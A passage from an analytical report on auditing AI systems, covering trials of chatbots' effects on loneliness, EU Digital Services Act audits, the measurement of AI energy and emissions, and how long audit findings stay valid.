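Complaints and incident records are the easiest evidence to collect, and they can reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for. They are a poor guide to how common the harm is or what caused it. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 1% of them would become depressed this year with or without it. Those 100,000 people might sincerely blame the chatbot even though it had no effect on them. And someone who gradually stops seeing friends because of the chatbot may never think to complain.

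In a user-led audit, the people who use a system look for its faults. Alicia DeVos and colleagues found in 2022 that people's own experiences of bias strongly guide where they look. That helps them find problems that professional auditors overlook, but it also means their findings are not a random sample of a system's faults.

Software can make these audits more systematic. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a tool that lets people test their guesses about how their personal data affects the content recommended to them. Its makers tried it with 15 people recruited through social media and word of mouth. A study of that size can show whether people find the tool usable, but it provides little evidence of how recommendations affect users in general.

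Most user-led audits also cannot change the system. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of RegretsReporter, a Mozilla project that collects users' reports of bad YouTube recommendations. Mozilla can learn what upset people, but not how they would have reacted to different recommendations.

### Changing what people see

Lam and colleagues propose the sociotechnical audit, in which researchers study an algorithm's outputs and also experiment on consenting users. They tried it on targeted advertising. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded every advert they received for a week. In the second week, the researchers paired participants at random and swapped their adverts, so that each person saw the ones meant for the other. The 244 people who finished the study received more than 500,000 adverts.

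Participants' average interest in the adverts they saw fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale after the swap replaced their own adverts with a stranger's. This supports the industry's claim that targeting works. But after a week of seeing a stranger's adverts, people rated that stranger's adverts about 17% more interesting than they had before the swap, while interest in their own adverts barely changed. Some of the advantage of targeting may therefore come from familiarity.

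The paper wrongly describes the 17% rise as more than one point on the scale. An average of about 2.9 after the rise implies a gain of about 0.4 points. The study swapped everyone's adverts in the same week, so no group kept its own adverts for comparison. People's ratings of their own adverts stayed stable, which makes a general change in mood an unlikely explanation but does not rule out all others. Only 61% of the people who joined completed both weeks.

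Browser extensions that change what users see let outsiders test an effect on users without the company's permission. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes one used on Twitter/X to switch people between the platform's algorithmic timeline and a chronological one. The method works best for things a browser can alter, such as the order of posts, and less well for a chatbot's personality or a phone app.

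### Two trials of chatbot use

Researchers have run randomised trials on chatbots, including one that compared versions of ChatGPT and one that took AI assistants away.

| | Fang and colleagues, 2025 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 people, about half of whom already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week | 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day |
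| Length | 28 days | 14 days, with a follow-up two weeks later |
| What chance decided | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and the type of conversation | Whether to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one |
| Loneliness | Slightly lower with voice than with text, at average levels of use | Slightly lower after 14 days without AI |
| What it cannot show | Whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier | Which product or feature is responsible |

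*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some chose their own topics, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were grateful for, or impersonal, such as how history shaped technology. The trial combined these three types of conversation with three versions of the chatbot, making nine groups.

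The effects were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the estimated difference from text was −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones (+0.03) but less emotional dependence on the chatbot. The advantages of voice diminished among people who used it for longer each day.

These estimates adjust for the time people spent chatting, but the version they received affected that time. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. The adjusted figures are therefore less trustworthy than a direct comparison of the randomised groups.

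The trial's best-known finding is that people who chatted for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start but did not assign anyone to chat for longer. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of, say, the holidays.

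Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering that question in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They used a browser extension to block AI assistants for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for longer. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from that group would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The group that went without AI for longer also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Some people said they had asked family or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The extra time without AI had no significant effect on mood, broader well-being or time spent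 working.

The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. During the trial itself, 14% of the longer group and 26% of the other group dropped out, which could bias the comparison if lonelier people were more likely to leave one group than the other. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts. About a fifth of those who finished in the longer group had broken the rules at some point, which probably made the effect look smaller.

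Participants in the trial knew which group they were in. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for those who gave it up for one day. Their expectations or the money could have influenced their answers. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may not have taken part.

A third trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found no overall effect on loneliness. It assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. This result does not contradict the other two, because the trial could easily miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of around 0.4.

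Trials like these are within an auditor's budget. Zhao and colleagues would have paid participants about $40,000 in total if everyone had completed every survey and followed the rules. Staff time would add a lot, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that even an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 or more. An auditor would probably learn more from comparing two versions of a product, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, than from taking AI away. The company can replace a version that does harm, but it can't work out what to fix from a finding that people are less lonely without any AI assistant.

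### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires audits that are supposed to address effects on society. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and take measures against them. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that independent auditors then check whether the company has complied. If they find deficiencies, the company must correct them, describe the corrections in an implementation report, and be evaluated again.

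The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The law quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) requires any opinion other than "positive" to come with recommended measures and a timeframe. New York's hiring law requires less after a bad result.

According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the audit is meant to determine whether companies are meeting their obligations. A platform could assess a risk carefully, respond with sensible measures and earn a positive opinion without making children any safer. Auditors also have little guidance on judging the risks themselves. *Click, Branch, Audit* (September 2026) reported that methodological frameworks for assessing systemic risks under the Act were still missing.

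This year's Digital Services Act risk reports mostly describe procedures. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Most companies now compare their child protection processes with guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. That figure measures TikTok's work, but not how many AI-generated videos it missed or whether the labels changed what anyone believed. TikTok could test whether labels change beliefs by showing the same videos with and without labels to randomly chosen viewers.

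Scott and Jahangir could have missed a measured effect because they searched the reports with a tool that matches exact words, and because some companies had not yet published their reports. But their description fits what the law requires auditors to do.

An audit of procedures can still produce a firm verdict. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Researchers could test Pornhub's prediction by tracking where people go when a site introduces age checks. The repeated verdict shows that an adverse opinion alone does not make a company change.

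Outside researchers can check some of the findings of official audits. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes that audits with simulated accounts can serve as an independent check on the reports required by the Digital Services Act. Simulated accounts can reveal what TikTok shows to a 15-year-old, but not how the 15-year-old reacts. The study adds that their results can be hard to reproduce and may not stay valid for long.

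This system is starting to cover chatbots. Google's latest risk assessments include unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, will face risk assessments and independent audits. If those audits cover only search, they could miss the long personal conversations in which someone might come to depend on a chatbot.

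### What happens to a report of harm

An auditor can use governance review to trace what a company does with reports of harm, though the review cannot measure loneliness itself. Suppose a mother writes to a chatbot company that her son talks to its product for six hours a day and has stopped seeing his friends. An auditor can follow her message through the company to find out whether it reached someone who can change the product or a support agent who replied with a link to the help page.

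The auditor would also ask what prompts the company to act on user reports. If its policy is to investigate after 20 similar reports in a month, the auditor can count the reports and check whether an investigation began. The count depends on how staff classify the messages, so the auditor should read a random sample, including some filed under "billing" or "other".

Suppose the company responded by adding a reminder to take breaks. Its records may show that the reminder went live on time, but not that anyone took a break. The auditor should ask whether the company compared users who received the reminder with users who did not, and what it measured. If the company measured only whether users kept their subscriptions, it still doesn't know whether the reminder helped.

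Researchers who followed up Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of face classifiers found that companies had built less biased products after learning of the bias, as Lam and colleagues note. An auditor could similarly check whether a fix changed a system's effects on users by repeating a trial with the corrected version.

### People who never chose the system

Trials of chatbots recruit their users, but many systems mainly affect other people. Recruiters use hiring software, for example, but its results affect applicants. Someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image may never have opened the app that produced it. X is under investigation over such images from its chatbot, Grok. In its risk assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes these images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as content made elsewhere. A survey of X's users would not reach victims who have no account.

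Auditors can reach some of these people in other ways. An employer could forward the auditor's invitation to a random sample of rejected applicants, and the auditor could ask those who accept what happened to them afterwards. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told the Barcelona conference that an audit should also give people who have been harmed a way to contest how a system was built and what it does. An auditor can check whether the company's complaints process is open to people without an account.

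Auditors sometimes cannot run experiments. Lam and colleagues give the example of journalists who investigated an algorithm used in bail and sentencing decisions. The journalists could not have asked judges to rule on real defendants with different algorithms to see what changed. In such cases an auditor has to compare past decisions, and the defendants may differ in ways that the records do not show.

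Effects also spread from users to the people around them. When participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues asked coworkers for help instead of using AI, the coworkers may have enjoyed the company or resented the interruption, but the trial did not measure either. Giving up AI could also affect a person quite differently if everyone in the office did so at once.

Researchers can measure these effects by randomly assigning whole offices or schools instead of individuals, but this takes many more people, because those in the same place tend to resemble one another. The sample has to grow by a factor of

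1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 people per office and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so a trial that needed 1,000 individuals would need about 3,450 people in 69 offices.

A similar trial could measure the loss of skills. Some schools would get an AI tutor a year before others, and pupils at all of them would then take the same test without it. But if pupils also used several companies' chatbots at home, the result would be hard to attribute to one company, and if a decline took ten years to appear, the products involved would no longer exist. Brundage and colleagues are therefore right to leave such changes out of company audits. Governments and universities are better placed to study them, though they would need companies' data on who uses AI and for what. An auditor can check whether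 a company that has promised to share such data does so.

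## Whether environmental effects belong in an AI audit

Mökander wanted audits to cover the natural environment as well as users and society. An auditor can read an AI system's electricity use from a meter, whereas the system's effects on people's skills or friendships are hard to trace to one company. Whether audits should cover environmental damage depends on how well auditors can tie it to a particular system, and on whether somebody else is better placed to do so.

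### The case for including them

Data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). They are projected to use 945 TWh by 2030. These numbers include streaming and ordinary cloud services, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

Developers' choices strongly affect how much energy a system uses. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that environmental impacts are roughly proportional to model size, so a model ten times bigger has about ten times the impact when generating the same amount of text. Outside estimates in *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) range from under 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide per query for some small models to over 14 grams for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. A company that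 sends every simple question to its largest model could start using a smaller one for those questions within a week.

Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026), in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, complain that developers offer little transparency about environmental impact and that people benchmark models on accuracy, speed and cost but not sustainability. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counts 36 government frameworks on AI's environmental impact, of which only six have legal force. Even six seems too high, because one of them is a Panamanian bill that legislators had not yet adopted.

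### The case for leaving them to others

Environmental assessment requires different skills from testing a system's outputs. Someone who is good at tricking a chatbot into explaining a cyberattack probably can't estimate the emissions from manufacturing a chip. For its environmental assessment, Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, ADEME, and had two more consultancies review the result.

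Other kinds of reporting may also suit the subject better. A cooling plant serves every system in the building, and a drought affects a town whichever model the servers are running. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme for individual data centres. It would apply to sites with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, and the first labels should appear in 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). The technology industry's trade body objects to the scheme (Peters, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, 2026).

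These alternatives have gaps. Le Goff (2026) points out in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* that the EU's directive on corporate sustainability reporting imposes no sanctions on companies that fail to comply, and that site-by-site assessments miss the cumulative effect of building more data centres. Customers also can't use a site's rating to find out which of two chatbots uses less energy.

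The objection that environmental effects would dilute an audit is harder to answer. If an audit of a whole frontier company took as many hours as the AstraZeneca audit, it would have about 167 hours for each combination of risk and evidence. Adding the environment as a fifth risk would cut that to 133. An auditor who has three weeks with a model that might help attackers should probably spend them testing for that danger.

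Hiring specialists would supply the missing expertise, and reporting environmental results separately would stop a low electricity bill from offsetting weak safeguards. But somebody has to pay for the extra hours. It seems reasonable to include environmental effects when the company makes a claim about them, when the law requires a figure, or when the client pays for the extra work.

### From one prompt to tonnes of carbon

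The basic calculation is short:

operational emissions = equipment energy × data-centre overhead × grid carbon intensity

Equipment energy is the electricity that chips and servers use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's energy divided by the equipment's energy, so a PUE of 1.2 means cooling and power conversion add 20% overhead. Grid carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity.

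Suppose a chatbot's equipment uses an average of 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt, the overhead is 1.2, and users send 100 million prompts a day. The daily energy use is

0.3 Wh × 1.2 × 100,000,000 = 36 megawatt-hours (MWh)

At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, using 36 MWh a day produces 14.4 tonnes. If the company then halves the energy per prompt while the number of prompts triples, the daily total rises to 54 MWh and 21.6 tonnes. The company could truthfully report a 50% cut in energy per prompt even though its total energy use rose by 50%, so an audit report should give both figures.

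The 0.3 Wh figure has to be a mean, because multiplying a median by the number of prompts doesn't give the total energy. If 90 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and 10 long ones use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 0.68 Wh. An estimate based on the median would miss about 70% of the energy.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) can also mislead, because it is the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. A site whose equipment uses 30 MWh a day and whose overhead uses another 6 MWh has a PUE of 1.2, and its PUE would stay the same if both figures doubled.

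| | Equipment | Overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 MWh | 6 MWh | 36 MWh | 1.20 |
| With more efficient chips | 20 MWh | 6 MWh | 26 MWh | 1.30 |
| After expansion and better cooling | 60 MWh | 9 MWh | 69 MWh | 1.15 |

A data center can get its worst efficiency score when it uses the least energy. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) describes a related "efficiency paradox", in which operators keep their scores low, which counts as good, by refitting sites to handle larger AI workloads, and this strains local electricity and water supplies. The paper uses an illustrative facility rather than measurements of real ones, so it is better evidence that good scores can hide growth than of how often they do.

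### Where to draw the boundary

Before measuring anything, an auditor has to decide what counts as part of the system. This choice, the system boundary, can matter more than the accuracy of the meters.

Running finished models, known as *inference*, accounts for an estimated 60% of AI's energy use, according to *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026). Dividing the rest among prompts requires guessing how long the model will be used. Suppose training the chatbot in the example emitted 5,000 tonnes. Over a year of use at 100 million prompts a day, that adds 0.14 grams to each prompt, about as much as answering it. If the company retires the model after three months, training adds 0.55 grams.

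Making servers and building data centres causes emissions before anyone uses them. Assessors call these embodied emissions and spread them over the equipment's working life. These emissions are hard to estimate, and Mistral says nobody has yet made a reliable inventory of the impacts of manufacturing AI chips.

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, which saves electricity. An operator that switches to air cooling in a dry region may therefore lower its water use but raise its PUE (the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment), so an auditor should look at both. Only some companies count the water used by the power stations that supply them. Location matters too, since a litre taken from a river in flood does less harm than a litre from a shrinking aquifer.

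Life-cycle assessors convert the minerals used in hardware into an equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce element. Extracting a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, while a kilogram of copper counts as almost nothing. Mistral reported 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent for its Large 2 model, the same as extracting about 280 kilograms of gold.

A *location-based* carbon figure uses the average emissions of the grids that supply a company, so it better reflects the power its machines draw on. A *market-based* figure gives the company credit for clean energy it has contracted to buy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that emissions from Google's data centres in 2024 averaged 345 grams per kWh by the first method and 94 by the second. Because both figures describe the same electricity, an auditor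 should ask for both.

### Google's prompts and Mistral's life cycle

Two disclosures from 2025 show how much these choices matter. Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the energy used per text prompt in the company's Gemini assistant. They recorded the power drawn by the machines assigned to Gemini, including idle ones kept ready for surges in demand, added the data-centre overhead, and divided by the number of prompts. Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model and of replies from its assistant, Le Chat.

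| | Google, Gemini | Mistral, Large 2 and Le Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt, May 2025 | Reply of 400 tokens (short pieces of text) |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Emissions (CO₂ equivalent) | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Materials | Not covered | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |
| Carbon accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
| Making the hardware | Counted in emissions | Counted |
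| Training | Left out | In a separate total |
| Users' own devices | Left out | Left out |
| Outside review | None mentioned | By the consultancies Resilio and Hubblo |

Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's and its water figure 173 times, but this doesn't establish that Mistral's model is worse for the environment. Part of the emissions gap comes from carbon accounting. With Google's location-based factor, the electricity for a median prompt would produce 0.083 grams of emissions instead of 0.023. Adding 0.010 grams for hardware would bring the total to 0.093 grams, nearly three times Google's published result.

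The water figures differ in scope: Google counted only the water that evaporated in cooling its data centres, while Mistral counted upstream impacts such as manufacturing. Elsworth and colleagues still describe their 0.26 millilitres as "orders of magnitude less" than Mistral's 45, a comparison they should have avoided given their own warnings about boundaries.

The units differ too. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google did not precisely define a prompt, and a typical Gemini reply may be longer or shorter than 400 tokens. Google also calculated its median in an unusual way. Its researchers ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average, so the heaviest prompts hardly affect the result.

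Even the month of measurement can change an emissions figure substantially. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies roughly 1.4 grams in May 2024, more than Mistral's figure. Most of that reduction came from changes to the models, which cut energy per prompt 23-fold.

Google's study has the advantage of measuring a huge working service directly. It also shows that a narrow boundary can understate energy use, since counting only the active AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres gave 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh. Mistral's study covers more kinds of environmental damage and had outside reviewers, though the company calls it a "first approximation". Its wording is also unclear in places. Mistral presents 20,400 tonnes of emissions as the footprint of training Large 2 "after 18 months of usage", which The Decoder,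 in *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*, interprets as including operation as well. An auditor would have to establish what the figure covers before checking it.

### What companies and outsiders published in 2026

Google's environmental report for 2025, released in June 2026, shows that an audit can find either a fall or a rise in emissions depending on whether it counts the manufacture of chips. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's sustainability chief, Brandt (2026), announced a 2% fall in operational emissions. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported from the same document that total emissions rose 18%, the largest annual increase Google has disclosed, mainly because of the manufacture of AI hardware. Electricity use rose 37% and water consumption 34%.

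According to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) repeats the 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt. The highlights on the report's web page include no newer figure for the median prompt, but they do include 58 million tonnes of "avoided" emissions. Google calculated this figure by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action. An auditor can check the arithmetic and question the scenario, but can't measure avoided emissions directly.

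In September, the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for outsiders to estimate the energy use of models that only their owners can measure. It matches each closed model to open models that perform similarly on known hardware. By default, the group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes an overhead multiplier of 1.45 and on-site gas power at 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, though users can change both. With these defaults, each kWh of equipment energy produces 928 grams of carbon dioxide, compared with about 102 using Google's reported overhead of 1.09 and market-based factor of 94. Two analysts who agree on the equipment's energy use could therefore differ ninefold on its carbon emissions.

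Almost anyone can roughly estimate the environmental impact of an open model. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, the software developer Wickham (2026) started from the rated power of an eight-chip server, which is about 12.7 kilowatts before overhead (11.2 for the chips and 1.5 for the other parts). He left out training and chip manufacturing. Such estimates help customers compare products, but they can't replace the AI developer's own measurements in an audit.

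### What EU law and ISO standards require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. If the figure is unknown, they may base it on the amount of computation used. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice has a box for training energy in MWh. A provider can enter "N/A" if a supplier withholds critical information, but must state what is missing. For inference, the provider reports the computation needed for a benchmark task but not the energy used to serve real customers. These entries are available to regulators on request but not to the public.

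The form leaves out a lot if inference accounts for most of the energy. Le Goff criticises the Act for focusing on development and largely neglecting use. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the legal duty as covering training and operation, so the form may be narrower than the law.

High-risk systems, such as hiring software, face weaker energy rules than some lawmakers wanted. FEDMA's *AI Act Changes following EP political compromise 2 May 2023* (2023) reproduces a European Parliament compromise text that would have required developers to build these systems so that their energy use could be measured and logged. The final law instead requires the Commission to request standards on reducing energy use, and encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Standards bodies have not yet delivered those standards, according to *Energy and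 resource efficiency*, an undated page by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. An auditor who examines a hiring system under the Act therefore has no energy limit to apply.

More detailed rules may follow. The Commission has consulted developers on how to measure energy use across a model's life and on a possible energy and emissions label (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). In October, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed an inquiry into the subject by urging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

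The relevant ISO standards are voluntary and mainly set out how to measure environmental effects. Mistral followed ISO 14040 and 14044, which cover life-cycle assessment. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, cites ISO 14067, which covers the carbon footprint of products. The ISO/IEC 30134 series defines indicators for data centres, including one for the energy efficiency of servers that was amended in 2025. None of these standards caps a model's energy use, and neither does ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can follow them all and still run a wasteful model.

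### What a combined audit would check

Suppose the company in the earlier example claims that its chatbot uses 36 MWh a day. The auditor first lists every model involved, including the small ones that filter or route prompts, and finds out which machines run them. The auditor then takes power readings for those machines, including idle time, adds the overhead, and compares the total with the claim. Dividing the total by the number of prompts in the server logs gives the energy per prompt.

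Next the auditor compares the result with the site's electricity bill. If the bill shows 60 MWh a day, someone has to account for the other 24. Training or another product may have used them, or the company may have left out machines it keeps on standby for the chatbot. For a carbon claim, the auditor also reads the clean-energy contracts and recalculates the figure with the location-based method.

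Companies that use someone else's model can measure only part of its environmental effects. *VERA* (2026), a tool for assessing language models against the AI Act, records the energy used during an evaluation on the institution's own hardware. Its makers don't treat this reading as a complete environmental measure, partly because a company that runs an open model may be unable to observe how much energy the model's training used.

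An auditor can measure how much energy a system uses. To find out whether anyone at the company cared about this, the auditor also needs records of the decisions that determine energy use.

| Decision | Record to examine | Reading to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | A dated comparison of smaller and larger models on quality and energy | The share of real prompts that each model handles |
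| Site | An assessment of the local grid and water supply | Electricity and water meters at the site |
| Release | The energy forecast given to the people who approved the release | Total energy use in the following months |

Auditors can use dates to check whether an assessment could have influenced a decision. If the company signed the lease in March and assessed the water supply in June, the assessment did not influence the choice of site. Auditors can also compare the minutes with the logs, because the minutes may record that managers chose a small model to save energy when the large one still answers most prompts.

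A company may have good reason to choose a larger model, for example if the smaller one gives patients dangerous advice. Without a legal limit on energy use, the auditor can report only whether managers considered it and why they decided as they did. The French standards body AFNOR has published a framework of 31 practices for limiting an AI project's environmental impact, which could serve as a voluntary baseline.

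The auditor should also check what happened after the release. If managers approved the chatbot on a forecast of 36 MWh a day and the meters now show 54, the forecast may have been wrong about energy per prompt or about demand. If the chatbot uses more energy per prompt than expected, the remedy is probably an engineering fix. If demand exceeded the forecast, managers have to decide whether to limit use, buy more clean power or accept the higher total. The auditor can find out whether anyone has asked them to make that decision.

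## How long an audit finding stays valid

Test results and governance findings go out of date, as energy measurements do. A chatbot that used 36 MWh a day when an auditor read its meters may use 54 MWh a day a few months later, but the audit report will still show the first figure. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Auditors can date a finding and let readers judge whether it is too old to rely on. New York's hiring law takes roughly this approach by accepting any bias audit from the past year. Auditors can also repeat their work on a schedule, or use software that checks the system constantly, which they call continuous auditing. More frequent checks find new faults sooner, but they cost more and raise more false alarms.

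### What changes after the auditor leaves

After an audit, a company may replace its model, rewrite the prompts, loosen a filter or connect a chatbot to a payment system. Even if the software stays the same, customers may start asking about new subjects, attackers may learn new techniques, and the only employee who read the complaints may change jobs.

Measured changes can be large. Google's researchers, for example, credited a year of changes to its models with a 23-fold cut in energy per prompt. In Transluce's study of user identity, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in its reasoning far more often than the latest models did. An auditor who had tested Opus 4.5 and decided that reading a model's reasoning was a fair way to spot the influence of user identity would have been too confident in that method for its successors. A finding can also become too harsh, as in Barcelona, where the gender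 gap in shortlisting narrowed over five years.

Comparing a model with its earlier version requires either the old model or good records of it. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, outsiders usually can't test the earlier version. Auditors should therefore save their exact inputs, settings and outputs so they can repeat the test later and see what changed.

### Continuous auditing

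Accountants have discussed continuous auditing since 1989. In finance, software checks records such as purchase orders and invoices against fixed rules soon after each transaction, and reports exceptions to an auditor. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) applies the idea to AI, and defines continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that supports auditors by continuously and automatically checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards.

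For hiring software, a program could recalculate the impact ratio every night from the past 90 days of decisions and alert the auditor if it fell below 0.8. The program could not check a principle such as fairness until someone turned it into a standard that a machine can apply, so Minkkinen and colleagues leave principles out of their definition.

Most companies already monitor their products, and their calculations may be identical to those used in continuous auditing. The difference is who controls the monitoring. A product manager who gets too many alerts from the company's own monitoring can mute them or raise the threshold. In continuous auditing, the criteria are fixed in advance and the exceptions go to an auditor. However, Minkkinen and colleagues think the method suits internal audit teams best because it needs constant access to the system, so the auditor may be an employee of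 the company being audited.

Few ready-made methods for continuous auditing existed when one study scored published frameworks and tools on six criteria, including whether the checks were automatic, repeated and close to real time. The largest group, 18 publications, met two criteria or fewer. In *Keeping AI in Check*, Brackmann likewise argues that COBIT, a framework for managing IT, and the 2018 edition of ISO's auditing guidelines lack procedures for auditing AI systems continuously as they develop.

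Minkkinen and colleagues also ask who audits the automated auditor, and they recommend keeping these tools simple and transparent. Anyone can check a nightly ratio of two selection rates by hand, but an AI model that grades a chatbot's answers is much harder to check, and its provider may update it too. If the failure rate doubles after an update, the chatbot may have got worse or the grader may have become stricter. To tell which, the auditor can have the new grader re-mark a batch of old answers.

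### Intervals, triggers and lapse conditions

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide how often to check something based on how quickly it changes. Governance, safety culture and information security change slowly, so auditors would review them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, new releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review of whether the company followed its controls and made sensible decisions. Automated checks would cover the fastest-changing things, such as a model's behaviour, configuration and use. A rare change may matter more than a common one, so speed isn't the only consideration.

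They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A certificate would specify the model version, the safety configuration, how customers access the system, and which changes would require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it.

The table applies the scheme to a company that uses hiring software.

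| Finding | Next check | The finding lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| The head of risk can block a release | In a year | The company rewrites its release policy |
| The model passes the bias test | At the next version | The model or its instructions change |
| Recruiters often overrule the score | In six months | The software starts rejecting people automatically |
| The live software matches the audited version | Every day, by an automated check | Any recorded setting differs |

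The hard part is deciding which changes to a system should invalidate an audit finding. If a company makes 1,000 updates a year and each one cancels its certificate, the average certificate will last less than nine hours. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how big a change must be to require recertification.

AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to a consultation by the international Financial Stability Board, offers a list of candidates. It includes changes to:

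- the model, its provider or its safety settings
- prompts, data sources and guardrails
- the tools an agent can use and the transactions it can approve
- human oversight and monitoring
- the customers, countries or purposes the system serves

The list also covers new threats, incidents and near misses. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one. If an agent gains the power to issue larger refunds, for example, the assessor would repeat only the tests of payment limits. This is sensible as long as somebody can show that the change didn't affect anything else. That is easier to show for a payment limit than for a new prompt, because one added instruction can change a language model's answers to many kinds of questions.

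Small changes can also add up. Take a hiring tool that had an impact ratio of 0.95 when the auditor tested it. If each monthly update multiplies the ratio by 0.98, nobody comparing one version with the last will see much difference, but after a year the ratio will be

0.95 × 0.98¹² = 0.75

and it will have fallen below 0.8 in the ninth month. Each new version should therefore be compared with the audited one as well as with its predecessor. The company also has a reason to label its updates "minor", so the auditor should test a random sample of those.

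The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act confirmed that a type of high-risk system already on the market before the new requirements apply can stay there without meeting them. This exemption lapses if the system's design changes significantly, which gives providers some reason to delay improvements or describe them as insignificant.

### AIUC-1 and the EU's Article 72

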